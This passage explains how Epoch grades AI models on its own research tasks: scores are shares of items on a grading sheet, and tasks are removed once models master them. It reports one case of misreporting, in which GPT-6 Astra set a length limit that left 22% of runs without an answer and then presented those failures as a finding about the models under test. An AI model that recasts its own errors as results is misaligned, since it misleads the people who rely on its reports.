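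The percentages are shares of the items on a grading sheet. The best models scored 65% in an earlier round, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this was not close to success, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. In one output, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on text length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test.

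Epoch grades models against a standard, not against measured human performance. Employees' first drafts would probably miss some items too, and blind grading of employees' and models' drafts together would show how many. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will cover only the work they still do badly, and it could stay low even as Epoch gives them more of its work.
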